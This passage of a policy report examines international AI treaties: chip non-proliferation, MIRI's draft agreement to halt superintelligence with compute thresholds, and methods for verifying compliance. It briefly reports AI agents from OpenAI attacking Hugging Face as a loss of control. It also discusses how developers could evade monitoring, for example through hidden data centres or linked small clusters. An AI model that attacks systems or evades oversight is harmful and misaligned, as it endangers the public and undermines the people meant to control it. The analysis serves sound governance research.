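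Belfield expects the agency to grow out of the network of national AI institutes. The institutes would first agree on how to test models, and governments would turn the tests into shared standards. The agency could then compare what companies publish with what they promised. Inspections would come last and cover only the largest data centres. Belfield points out that the IAEA took thirteen years after its founding to agree on a model for its inspections.

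The treaty would control the most advanced data-centre chips. These make up less than 1% of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips, so phones, laptops and most ordinary computing would be unaffected. The supply chain is even more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each type of equipment that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three companies. Those companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so a handful of governments could run the whole system.

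A country could buy large numbers of these chips only if it regulated frontier AI to the agency's standards and tracked the chips it had. The standards could cover risk assessments before training, protection against theft, and tests of the finished model. Exporters would refuse to sell to a country the agency had not certified, but they could reconsider once it complied. Similarly, the NPT lets parties export nuclear material and equipment only where IAEA safeguards apply.

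In one respect, chips would give exporters more leverage than uranium does. Uranium keeps indefinitely, but chips fall behind newer generations within a few years, so a country could not stockpile enough of them and then ignore the rules. Exporting countries with strict rules at home would also have their own reason to enforce the agreement, because they would not want companies to move to a "compute haven" with no rules.

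The agreement would also avoid the NPT's fixed classes, because a country would qualify by what it does and no cut-off date would permanently exclude it. But the sanction works only against importers. American companies design many of the most advanced chips, and Taiwan, which manufactures most of them, relies on American protection. It is hard to imagine Taiwan refusing to supply the United States because an American developer had failed an inspection.

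Belfield considers an agency made up of American allies more likely than one that includes China, because of general hostility, China's objections to American export controls, and fears of Chinese espionage. Belfield argues that the agreement would still be better for China than existing controls, since it would give China a way to regain access to chips. But China might see little value in the offer if its rivals wrote and interpreted the rules. Other large buyers, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, could also resent having to ask for certification.

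Controls also encourage smuggling, training methods that need fewer chips, and the growth of rival suppliers. In 2024, Belfield judged that smuggling was limited and that an independent Chinese supply chain was years if not decades away. But China already makes AI chips, so the exporters' leverage will shrink as its chip industry improves. The scheme also assumes that better models will continue to need enormous training runs, and Belfield accepts that the case for it would be much weaker if they did not.

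### Non-proliferation, verified limits or a monopoly?

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager compare a non-proliferation regime with two stronger arrangements. Under verified limits, all states, including the leading ones, would accept a cap on AI development and let others check that they kept to it. Under an international monopoly, a single body would develop the most advanced AI, much as Acheson and Lilienthal proposed for atomic energy.

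| | Non-proliferation | Verified limits | International monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may develop advanced AI | A few major powers | Any state, up to the limit | One international body |
| Main checks | Goods that cross borders | Activities inside every country | Key inputs such as chips |
| Precedent | The NPT and export control groups | None that binds major powers on a comparable technology | The plans of 1946, which failed |
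| Main weakness | The club may keep racing | Cheating may go undetected for too long | Someone may capture the body and its power |

Non-proliferation is the easiest of the three to start. It protects the position of the powerful states whose support it needs, and tracking shipments between countries is less intrusive than watching what happens inside them. Cheating also matters less, because the tenth country to get a weapon changes the balance of power far less than the first.

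Such regimes tend to weaken over time, however. Companies in member countries want to sell to excluded countries, and governments overlook violations by friendly states. Pressure to relax the rules grows when the danger seems to recede. After the Cold War, for example, Western governments replaced a strict system of export controls on the Soviet bloc with the weaker Wassenaar Arrangement.

Verified limits would address more of the danger but have the worst record. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager examine several apparent precedents and reject them all. Major powers gave up biological weapons when they already had nuclear ones, which were more useful. They agreed not to station nuclear weapons in space at a time when putting them there offered little military advantage. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences that did not yet work well, and the United States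 left it once the technology looked more promising.

An AI limit would be harder to keep than any of these. Inspectors would have to detect a violation early enough for other states to stop it, and each major power would want assurance that it would be no worse off if the agreement collapsed. A limit could make a race more dangerous by holding several competitors just below the same breakthrough, where any of them might gain a decisive lead by cheating.

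Giving one international body a monopoly on large training runs would require less intrusive inspection than verifying limits on national projects. Inspectors would not have to judge what each national project was for, because no country would have enough chips to run one. The body might also get so far ahead that nobody would try to compete. But a state that gained control of the body would have enormous power, and developing countries in particular would hesitate to trust such an institution. One suggested protection is to make every large training run depend on digital keys held by several governments. Another is to build the data centres where any major power could easily destroy them.

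The three conclude that it is too soon to choose, mainly because the answer depends on facts that are still unknown. If the danger levels off as AI improves, non-proliferation could be enough. If it keeps growing, the leading states will also need limits, which depend on verification methods that may or may not work. A monopoly becomes more realistic if the largest projects keep pulling ahead. They consider non-proliferation the most feasible of the multilateral options for now. They also recommend work that would help in all three cases, such as better ways of tracking advanced chips.

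Waiting for these answers could make verified limits harder to agree on. By Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager's own argument, a country with a clear lead will be reluctant to give it up, so agreement is easiest before anyone is far ahead.

### The main objections to the nuclear model

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many critics say the two technologies are too different for the comparison to be useful. Hatz replies that most uses of the comparison do not require close similarity. Researchers borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn from failures such as the Baruch Plan, and take ambitious ideas more seriously because governments once did. This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but copying the NPT does require AI to resemble nuclear technology in the ways that made the treaty work.

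Governments ran the early nuclear programmes, whereas private companies lead in AI. This may help, because companies have to obey the law in a way that states do not, as Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager point out, and even countries without leading developers can impose large fines on them. Belfield adds that regulators could concentrate on five to ten of the largest companies. But the advantage may not last, since governments are likely to become more directly involved as AI gains military importance.

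Copying is a more serious problem. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so inspectors could not detect the theft by taking inventory, as they can with plutonium. The usual reply is to control chips, which can't be downloaded. This works well for training but less well for finished models, because running a model takes far less computing power than creating it. Hatz notes that releasing a trained model has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine hardware controls.

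A non-proliferation treaty would therefore have to impose strict security duties on the club's own developers and stop them from publishing their most capable models for anyone to download, as several American and Chinese companies have done with some of theirs. Otherwise, countries outside the club could get the technology it refuses to export.

Critics also say that AI has had no Hiroshima, so governments lack a shared sense of danger. The Hugging Face attack alarmed many governments but killed nobody. Yet Hiroshima did not lead quickly to agreement either, since the Baruch Plan failed within about a year and a half of the bombing and the NPT came 23 years after it. According to Boudreaux and others, whose work Hatz summarises, the NPT became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading. They think a similar agreement on AI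 is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance would look like. If they are right, supporters of a treaty have more reason to work on that shared idea than to wait for a disaster.

The hardest objection to answer is that a treaty would permanently divide states. Supporters can offer access to AI services, financial help, or a route to membership like the one in Belfield's plan. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager think these would reduce the division but probably not remove it. They also point out that the cost of advanced AI already makes small countries dependent on large ones. A treaty, however, would make it unlawful for small countries to try to catch up, and their governments would want a lot in return for giving up that right.

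### The leading states could carry on

Even if the treaty met all these objections, it would do little about loss of control in the countries where such a loss may be most likely, because it would restrict the states that are behind and leave the leading ones free to build more capable systems. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, an American company, and keeping advanced AI out of other countries would not have changed how OpenAI tested them.

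Having fewer developers would reduce the risk of losing control of an AI system somewhat. Suppose that, in a given year, two leading companies each have a 5% chance of losing control of a system and eight others each have a 0.5% chance. If these chances are independent, the risk that at least one company loses control is about 13%. A treaty that stopped the eight but not the two leaders would reduce it to just under 10%. These numbers are invented, but non-proliferation would likewise reduce the risk only modestly whenever most of the danger comes from the most capable systems.

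Competition among the countries that a treaty still allowed to develop advanced AI could also be dangerous. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and others in which closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, and a treaty that excluded everyone except the United States and China might leave two such competitors. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager accept that non-proliferation is not enough if the remaining countries keep gaining from risky development. It would be enough if researchers learned to make one class of AI systems reliably safe and the alternatives were only slightly more capable, because developers would then have little reason to take risks.

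Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each survive a nuclear attack and strike back, an extra warhead added little to their security, and they eventually agreed on cuts. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made those cuts easier because neither had to keep a larger arsenal in case many other countries armed. Non-proliferation could help the leading AI states in the same way, since a government can slow down more safely if no third country is about to overtake it. The leading states would still have to negotiate their own limits separately, and the countries that had given up advanced AI would have little power to make them do so.

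## What would an agreement to halt work on superintelligence require?

Unlike a non-proliferation treaty, a halt agreement would also require the leading AI states to stop. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Scher and colleagues on its technical governance team published the draft, which has fifteen articles and a commentary, in November 2025. A shorter version, MIRI's *Summary*, followed in May 2026.

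The draft agreement is an example for negotiators to adapt, and its numbers are best guesses. It would stop general-purpose AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades, but people could keep using existing models.

### What would the draft ban?

Under Article I, no party may develop or deploy superintelligence, or try to. Nobody knows which step would produce it, so parties must also prevent work that "materially" advances towards it. They must help, or at least not obstruct, other parties that take reasonable measures against superintelligence projects in countries outside the agreement.

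These duties are too general for an inspector to check. Article IV therefore adds limits on training compute.

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Approval in advance, then monitoring |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of post-training | Banned |
| More than 10^24 FLOP | Banned |

Post-training is the further training a model gets after its first, large-scale stage, for example to make it better at reasoning. The draft also uses the term for any new training of a model that existed before the agreement. According to Scher and colleagues, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025 and had released many of them for anyone to download. Governments could not recall those copies, but the lower limit on post-training would stop people from improving them much.

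Officials could allow exceptions for uses such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations, even above 10^24 FLOP.

### Why limit both chips and training runs?

The draft also limits the AI chips anyone may keep together outside monitored facilities to 16 H100s, or other chips with the same total capacity. The H100 is a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

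An H100 can perform about 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) a second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose a developer gets 40% of that rate. Sixteen chips would then perform 16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP a second. Dividing each threshold by this rate gives the number of seconds needed to reach it.

| Threshold | Seconds on 16 H100s | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 1.6 million | 18 days |
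| 10^23 FLOP | 16 million | 6 months |
| 10^24 FLOP | 156 million | 5 years |

Scher and colleagues assume faster, less precise arithmetic and 50% utilization, and estimate that a cluster would take about a week to reach the lowest threshold and two years to reach the highest. Either way, someone with an unmonitored cluster could pass the monitoring threshold quickly but would need years to reach the threshold for the general ban. The post-training limit is less secure, since a determined group could work on a downloaded model for six months.

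The draft needs the cluster limit to cover unmonitored chips and the training limits to cover monitored ones. Without the cluster limit, a secret data centre with 100,000 H100s, running at the same 40% utilisation, would reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours, probably before anyone noticed. Without the training limits, the owner of a monitored data centre of that size could do the same thing legally.

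A developer could try to evade the cluster limit by linking ten small clusters in different cities, which would cut the five years to six months. The draft counts chips that work together on one job as a single cluster, wherever they are, but enforcing that rule would still require finding them.

Better training methods are a bigger threat to both limits. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, after four years about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP will be enough to achieve what takes 10^24 today. Sixteen H100s could perform that much computation in a little over three weeks. This is the main reason the draft restricts research as well as computing power.

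### How low are the thresholds?

The ban would cover training runs that use far less compute than current frontier models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released for download later that year, took about 5 × 10^24. Both exceed the proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP, though neither was the most capable model of its time. MIRI counted about 30 models that had passed 10^25 FLOP as of 2025, the first of them GPT-4. Estimates for the largest training runs of 2025 reach about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 500 times the proposed limit.

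Existing laws set their thresholds higher and require less. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, and California's law on frontier developers starts at 10^26. Both require developers to do things such as manage risks, but neither bans the model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes training compute as the most suitable metric available for finding models that deserve oversight and further scrutiny. Errors in this metric matter much more under a ban, because a harmless model wrongly caught by the threshold would be abandoned instead of going through some extra tests.

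In *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, MIRI's team says it would rather limit AI capabilities directly than limit training compute. But developers can estimate compute before they train a model, whereas they learn what the model can do only afterwards, when it may be too late to contain. The team set low compute thresholds because nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take. Researchers have found scaling laws that relate training compute to a model's error in predicting text, but these laws assume fixed algorithms and data, and they do not show at what point a model could, for example, do AI research by itself.

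The low limits also leave room for progress before the agreement takes effect, which the team imagined happening one or two years after it wrote the draft. One year has passed. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, 10^24 FLOP can already achieve roughly what took 3 × 10^24 in late 2025, and after a second year it will achieve what took 9 × 10^24. MIRI thinks recent progress has been faster than threefold, so negotiators who start late may need a lower limit than the one in the draft.

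### How does the draft compare with the earlier compute cap?

The limit of 10^24 FLOP is older than MIRI's draft. *Taking control* (2023) recommended it as a global cap, at about the size of ChatGPT, to be enforced by a multinational consortium. Miotti and Wasil's proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), puts a cap at the same level into treaty form. It also sets a lower threshold of 10^21 FLOP, which reviews often cite, above which developers would have to show that they follow suitable safeguards.

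| | Compute cap (2023) | MIRI's draft (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Special rules begin at | 10^21 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
| Ban begins at | 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for post-training |
| Also banned by name | Human-level AI and superintelligence | Superintelligence |
| Existing models above the limit | Illegal to possess or use | Legal to use |
| Research into better methods | No specific limits | Restricted |
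| Institutions | An agency that states would negotiate later | A council and a technical body from the start |

The earlier text has a much harsher rule on existing models. Taken literally, it would have made owning or running GPT-4 illegal, and two years later it would have covered dozens of models, many of them on private computers. MIRI's draft takes the existence of those models as given and focuses on preventing better ones.

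The two texts also differ on how to handle better algorithms. Miotti relies on the yearly reviews to lower the thresholds as dangerous systems need less compute. This would not restrict researchers, but the rules would cover smaller and smaller computers. MIRI's team would try to stop the algorithms from improving so that the thresholds could stay where they are.

### Can the law define superintelligence?

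The draft defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human abilities by enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A prosecutor could hardly prove in advance that a system had this capability.

*The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)* objects to defining a ban by the outcome it is meant to prevent, because a rule that depends on extinction can apply only when nobody is left to enforce it. Nuclear agreements regulate measurable things that come before a catastrophe, such as test explosions and kilograms of plutonium. The paper argues that a ban on AI should do the same, for example by prohibiting systems that can replicate on their own or acquire resources on a large scale. It also argues that if the only penalties were fines, companies would find the gaps in a vague rule and treat the fines as a business expense.

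*What could a policy banning AGI look like?* (2024) questions whether the difficulty of defining AGI, meaning AI with roughly human-level general ability, would make a ban unworkable, since courts routinely work with fuzzy definitions. A lawyer replies that society can survive a court's mistake about whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, but might not survive a mistake about superintelligence.

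MIRI's draft avoids much of the difficulty by presuming that anyone who trains a model without authorisation and exceeds the limits in Article IV was aiming for superintelligence. An inspector would have to prove only how much compute the developer used.

The lawyer is right that compute limits are a blunt substitute for limits on capabilities. But a rule about capabilities has the timing problem that MIRI describes, because a model must exist before anyone can test it. The draft uses both, with compute determining whether a run may begin and officials able to pause a monitored run if the model shows worrying abilities or behaviour.

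Some definitions remain loose. Scher and colleagues concede that their definition of AI may be too broad and could include spellcheckers. A narrower one might encourage developers to switch to a method it did not cover. The rules on research are looser still, because they set no numerical threshold for "materially" advancing towards superintelligence.

### Who would decide?

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. At first its only members would be the United States and China, and it could act only when both agreed. The Council would set policy and the budget and appoint a Director-General to run the Coalition Technical Body. The Technical Body would do the daily work, such as testing models and updating technical rules, but either Council member could veto its decisions.

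Suppose a company in Brazil wants to train a model with 10^23 FLOP. Brazil must report the run before it starts and give the technical body the training code, supervised access to the data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors then go to the data centre and check that the code uses only methods on an approved list, the AI Technique Whitelist. Both groups must approve the run in writing, and either can refuse or demand changes. During training, the technical body can ask for copies of the unfinished model and order the company to pause.

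The technical body would also test such models to judge whether the thresholds were still low enough, and could propose new ones, subject to the veto. If waiting would be dangerous, such as after a breakthrough, the Director-General could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. If the United States and China disagreed about the change, the old threshold would return. Because better methods weaken any fixed threshold, a deadlock would usually favour whichever country wanted looser rules.

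Brazil would have no vote on any of this. The Council would be a supranational body for most parties, but the United States and China would each have a veto.

An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, distributed power much more evenly. It gave every party a vote in an annual conference. A council of 15 had five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected members, and it took most decisions by majority, so the other members could outvote the United States or China. The earlier version also let a training run go ahead if the agency did not respond to a report within 30 days, whereas the later draft always requires explicit approval.

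Scher and colleagues defend the change by arguing that no agreement would work without the two leading AI powers, and that the rules can change faster if few governments have to agree. The Council could also admit other powerful states or invite them to its discussions. These are good reasons to give the two countries a veto over the thresholds, but weaker reasons to let their inspectors decide whether a Brazilian company may train a model that the agreement permits. Because Article IV does not limit the reasons for a refusal, an inspector could block a foreign competitor and claim to be acting out of caution.

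### Which research would have to stop?

Article VIII restricts research that could bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to check. It covers training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or greatly reduce the compute it needs. It also covers ways of training a model on scattered chips, the design of faster or more efficient AI chips, and advances in manufacturing them. A data centre full of more efficient chips would use less electricity and so be easier to hide.

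The technical body would classify each kind of restricted research as controlled or banned. Scientists could do controlled research under monitoring, but nobody could fund, host, teach or publish banned research. Work on particular uses of AI, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

The drafters worry about sudden advances, which could arrive with little warning, as well as gradual progress. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

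The transformer also shows how hard it would be to separate general research from applications. Google researchers introduced it in a 2017 paper on machine translation, which looks like the kind of specific use that Article VIII permits. A regulator would probably have seen the danger only after publication.

The restrictions could affect many people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier models. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and the main hardware companies employ around a million. Few of these people do work the agreement would ban, but many would have to find out whether theirs was allowed.

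The drafters rely partly on American nuclear law. Since 1946, certain information about nuclear weapons has counted as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. It is still unsettled whether this violates freedom of speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. The drafters also mention that American export rules treated encryption as a weapon until 1996, but this precedent is less encouraging because strong encryption spread around the world anyway.

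Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argue that the alternative is worse. If algorithms kept improving, people could eventually train dangerous models on ordinary home computers, and governments would have to monitor those too or give up. If Scher and colleagues are right about this trend, monitoring some thousands of specialists would intrude on far fewer lives. But the research ban would have to work nearly everywhere, because a single published paper could spread a forbidden method.

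Research controls could also slow the safety work that a halt is supposed to make time for. Researchers learn about controlling advanced AI partly by experimenting on the most capable models available, and some companies hope that AI systems will soon do much of this work themselves. Scher and colleagues reply that the first systems able to help might be untrustworthy or unable to solve the hardest problems, and that building better ones would add to the danger. The strength of this objection depends on how hard it is to align a superintelligence (make it reliably pursue what people want), and experts disagree widely about that.

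### How does this differ from nuclear non-proliferation?

The draft borrows heavily from nuclear treaties. Article I follows the opening article of the NPT. The draft cites two precedents for its numerical limits. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped American and Soviet underground tests at 150 kilotons, and START I, signed in 1991, set limits below the two sides' existing arsenals. The proposed training limit is likewise below the compute used to train existing models.

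The agreement would have to cover Taiwan's chipmakers, but Taiwan could not easily sign one led by Beijing and Washington because China claims the island. The drafters again found a nuclear precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities under an arrangement with the agency and the United States. It could accept AI inspections in a similar way.

The main difference from the NPT is that this agreement would make no exception for the leading powers. It also has less room for failure. The NPT has lasted even though four more states acquired nuclear weapons, but Scher and colleagues believe that one superintelligence, built anywhere, could be as dangerous as a large nuclear war. They therefore want much closer checks than the IAEA makes, and would let parties use force as a last resort.

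Governments would also be banning something that does not exist yet. The drafters cite the international protocol on blinding laser weapons as a precedent. That protocol bans the use and transfer of lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, but it contains nothing to stop anyone from making one by accident. The drafters accept that precedents show only that states can agree to such measures, not that the measures would work.

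Some of the NPT's inequality would remain. Parties could buy AI chips and run existing models under supervision, while countries outside the agreement would generally be refused chips. Countries that already had strong models would also gain an advantage, because their companies could keep selling those models while nobody else could legally train a general-purpose competitor of the same size.

### What would the world give up?

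Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI capabilities, hurt the AI industry and financial markets, and end the American lead, and that inspections might expose secrets. They also write that setting the limit too low would waste a huge amount of value. Exceptions for medicine and other specific uses would save some of it, but not the benefits of a better general-purpose model that could, for example, help with research in many fields.

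They reply that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. They point out that regulators of nuclear power and other dangerous industries take strict precautions against disasters that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

This reply is strong for anyone who accepts the 10%. The drafters cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. In it, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task, so most gave a lower figure. Someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand might accept a pause of a few years but not several decades, during which people would die of diseases that better AI might have helped to cure. The argument for accepting even a long delay is that most of AI's benefits would still come later, which extinction would rule out.

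Critics also fear that governments would abuse their power to monitor computing and track researchers. The drafters acknowledge the risk but consider the present course more dangerous, because one to ten people at a private company could end up controlling a superintelligence. They suggest safeguards such as narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries, though a Council with two members provides little multinational control.

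### What could make the agreement fail?

Scher and colleagues think their agreement would be enough to prevent superintelligence if states adopted it now, but MIRI describes the thresholds as a gamble. The limit of 10^24 FLOP works only if nobody can build a superintelligence below it with the algorithms and data that existed before the agreement. The monitoring threshold also depends on illegal research not advancing far enough to build one with 10^22 FLOP.

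A different approach to AI could get around both limits. Most of the draft assumes that capable models need thousands of specialised chips. If researchers found a method that needed only a few ordinary computers, monitoring data centres would not help much. The research restrictions can extend to other approaches, but a small group working on one would be hard to notice. MIRI also admits that governments probably could not reliably detect clusters as small as 16 H100s, even though the draft depends on a limit of that size.

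The draft also mostly controls the training of new models and leaves people free to run old ones. It says that, as of August 2025, existing models were not obviously capable enough to advance superintelligence much just by running. If models can do a large share of AI research, stopping new training is no longer enough, and inspectors would also have to monitor what people ask existing models to do. The agreement would therefore have to be more intrusive the longer states wait. MIRI already cited anecdotal evidence that AI was speeding up work inside AI companies, and Wagman has since treated such a speed-up as a warning sign.

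Countries could also cheat or refuse to join. The drafters think leaders might one day suspect a secret project abroad and have to decide whether to rely on the agreement or abandon it and build a superintelligence themselves.

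## Could breaches be detected and answered?

Leaders would face that choice less often if inspectors could reliably find secret projects and other governments had a believable way to stop them. How hard this would be depends mainly on what an agreement limits.

### What does each structure need to check?

| Structure | What the parties need to check |
|---|---|
| Shared assessment | Nothing, since no state has promised to limit anything |
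| Light treaty on reports and tests | Whether developers report incidents and test their models honestly |
| Conditional treaty | Whether anyone carries out a large training run without the required audits, or continues after an order to stop |
| Non-proliferation treaty | Where advanced chips go and whether the countries that import them follow the rules |
| Halt agreement | Every sizeable cluster of chips, what those chips do and what researchers work on |

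A light treaty would be harder to check than it looks. Governments would mostly compare reports and test results, and the results are useful only if the tests measure the right thing. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that weapons inspectors rely on physical measurements, which trained experts can confirm against objective standards. Nobody has a comparable way to measure whether an AI system will cause harm.

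Inspectors would also have to make sure that the model a company submits for testing is the one it uses. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest running the tests on secure hardware that accepts only code both sides have approved. They warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a major government.

Limits on training are easier to check in one respect, because inspectors can count chips. In *How to Catch a GPU* (GPUs are a common type of AI chip), Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the job into three parts. Inspectors must make sure that new chips go only to monitored sites, find existing chips that are elsewhere, and confirm that monitored chips do no forbidden work. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the amount of compute needed for a violation shrinks.

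### Following chips from the factory

New chips are the easiest to control. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, according to Scher and Thiergart. Inspectors could count the chips as they leave the factory and record each transfer until the chips reach a registered data centre. Governments could probably set up a register of owners and locations in less than a year.

Customs and financial records would help to catch chip smuggling. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a region that suddenly imports far more chips than its declared data centres need. It also mentions an American precedent, the Blue Lantern programme, under which officials check the buyers of exported weapons before and after shipment.

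At the data centre, inspectors would compare each chip's identifier with the register, then install cameras and seals so that nobody could remove chips unnoticed between visits. Inspectors would need access to the site, but no new technology. Scher and Thiergart suggest moving AI chips into a few large data centres to reduce the number of sites that need guarding. Owners could still use their chips remotely.

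A chip could also report its location. It would exchange signals with servers in known places, and because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply would show that the chip was near the server. The chip would sign each reply with a secret key, so the method works only if nobody can extract that key. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought versions secure enough to resist a major government were at least two years away. Chips already in use would need extra hardware or replacement.

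### Finding sites that nobody has declared

No government has kept track of all the chips that companies have already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. More work could probably identify many of the remaining owners, but that might still leave around a million chips unaccounted for, which is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. A chip's location can also be unknown even when its owner is known, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers sites with only 15% of the chips.

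Governments can look for hidden sites without anyone's permission, using satellites, spies and intercepted communications. Arms control treaties call these methods national technical means, and treaties between the United States and Russia have forbidden each side to interfere with the other's.

Large data centres are fairly easy to recognise from above because they need so much cooling, but smaller ones are harder to identify. The table below combines Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions with the time each site would need to reach two compute thresholds, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP a second.

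| H100s | Power | Outward signs | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary cooling | 10 months | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling equipment like a hospital's or hotel's | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling plant unusually large for the building | 3 days | 10 months |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant and power supply | 7 hours | 29 days |

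Satellites would therefore suit a treaty with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, since a site too small to identify in satellite images would need years to cross it. They would be much less useful for the draft halt agreement, because a site with 1,000 chips could pass the agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP in a month. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program that searched satellite images identified every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones in its sample.

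Electricity records have a similar weakness, because smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also draw power steadily day and night, as data centres do. Inspectors would also have to deal with false alarms. By one estimate, the world has between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres that use more than 0.1 megawatts. A method that wrongly flagged 1% of them would produce 100 to 300 false alarms, perhaps to find one or two real violations.

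These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide. A determined government could conceal a site, disguise its purpose or spread the work over several places. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hiding 100,000 chips would be difficult, but they cannot rule it out. Some analysts worry about underwater data centres, although *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether anyone could build them at the scale needed for frontier training. But intelligence agencies may be able to find much more than researchers using public information. A secret data centre also needs builders, suppliers and staff, any of whom might reveal it.

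### Checking what the chips do

Most AI chips would keep running under any of these agreements, so inspectors would have to tell permitted work from forbidden work. In one approach, the owner of a data centre declares every job its chips have done, and inspectors check some of the declarations. The owner then has to show that the remaining chip time is too little for a forbidden training run.

If the compute threshold is low, inspectors must account for nearly all of the chips' time. Suppose that 10,000 H100s run for a year and inspectors can account for 95% of the chips' time. The other 5% could supply about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is six times the halt agreement's limit but only about a sixteenth of a 10^26 FLOP threshold.

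Researchers have proposed several ways to check what the chips have been doing, and none is completely ready.

| Method | How it works | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating declared jobs | Inspectors rerun part of a job and compare the results | A computing centre that both sides trust with secret code |
| Network devices | A device intercepts data passing between chips and checks it against the declared job | Suitable devices that both sides have vetted |
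| Power sensors | Meters help inspectors estimate how much work the chips did | Reliable estimates of the power each job should use |
| Features inside the chip | The chip keeps a secure record of its activity | Designs that resist tampering by governments |
| Slow outside connections | Small groups of chips can exchange data quickly only with one another | Limits that still leave room for useful work |

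The last method relies on a difference between training a model and using one. Training across many chips requires them to exchange huge amounts of data, whereas a model that answers questions in text sends very little to the outside world. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of about 128, with only slow connections outside each group. This would need only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to see any code. But it could block legitimate work with images and video, and training methods that need less communication would weaken it. A single group of 128 H100s could also reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven and a half months, so a halt agreement would need further checks.

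*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) argues that states could eventually have six largely independent layers of verification. Three would be technical: power sensors, network devices and features inside chips. The other three would depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. States will probably be able to circumvent the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The layers that depend on people need little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work.

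AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that governments don't have to wait for better technology. American and Chinese inspectors could work inside each other's leading AI companies, questioning staff and reading code, messages and records of computing jobs. Companies already log much of this information. With that access, inspectors could check detailed rules, such as a limit on how long AI agents may do research without supervision.

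This would expose trade secrets to a rival country. The essay replies that secrets already leak through spying, publications and employees who change jobs. But inspectors with full access could learn far more, and faster, than a rival can today. Inspectors inside known companies would also miss a secret project elsewhere, so governments would still have to count chips and search for hidden sites. Still, the essay is right that better technology is not strictly necessary. Scher and Thiergart also find that physical access can often make up for missing technical tools. Governments that wanted an agreement soon would have to accept more intrusive inspections than those that could wait.

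### Checking what researchers do

A halt agreement would also restrict research, which can leave very few traces. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had produced about half of them with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

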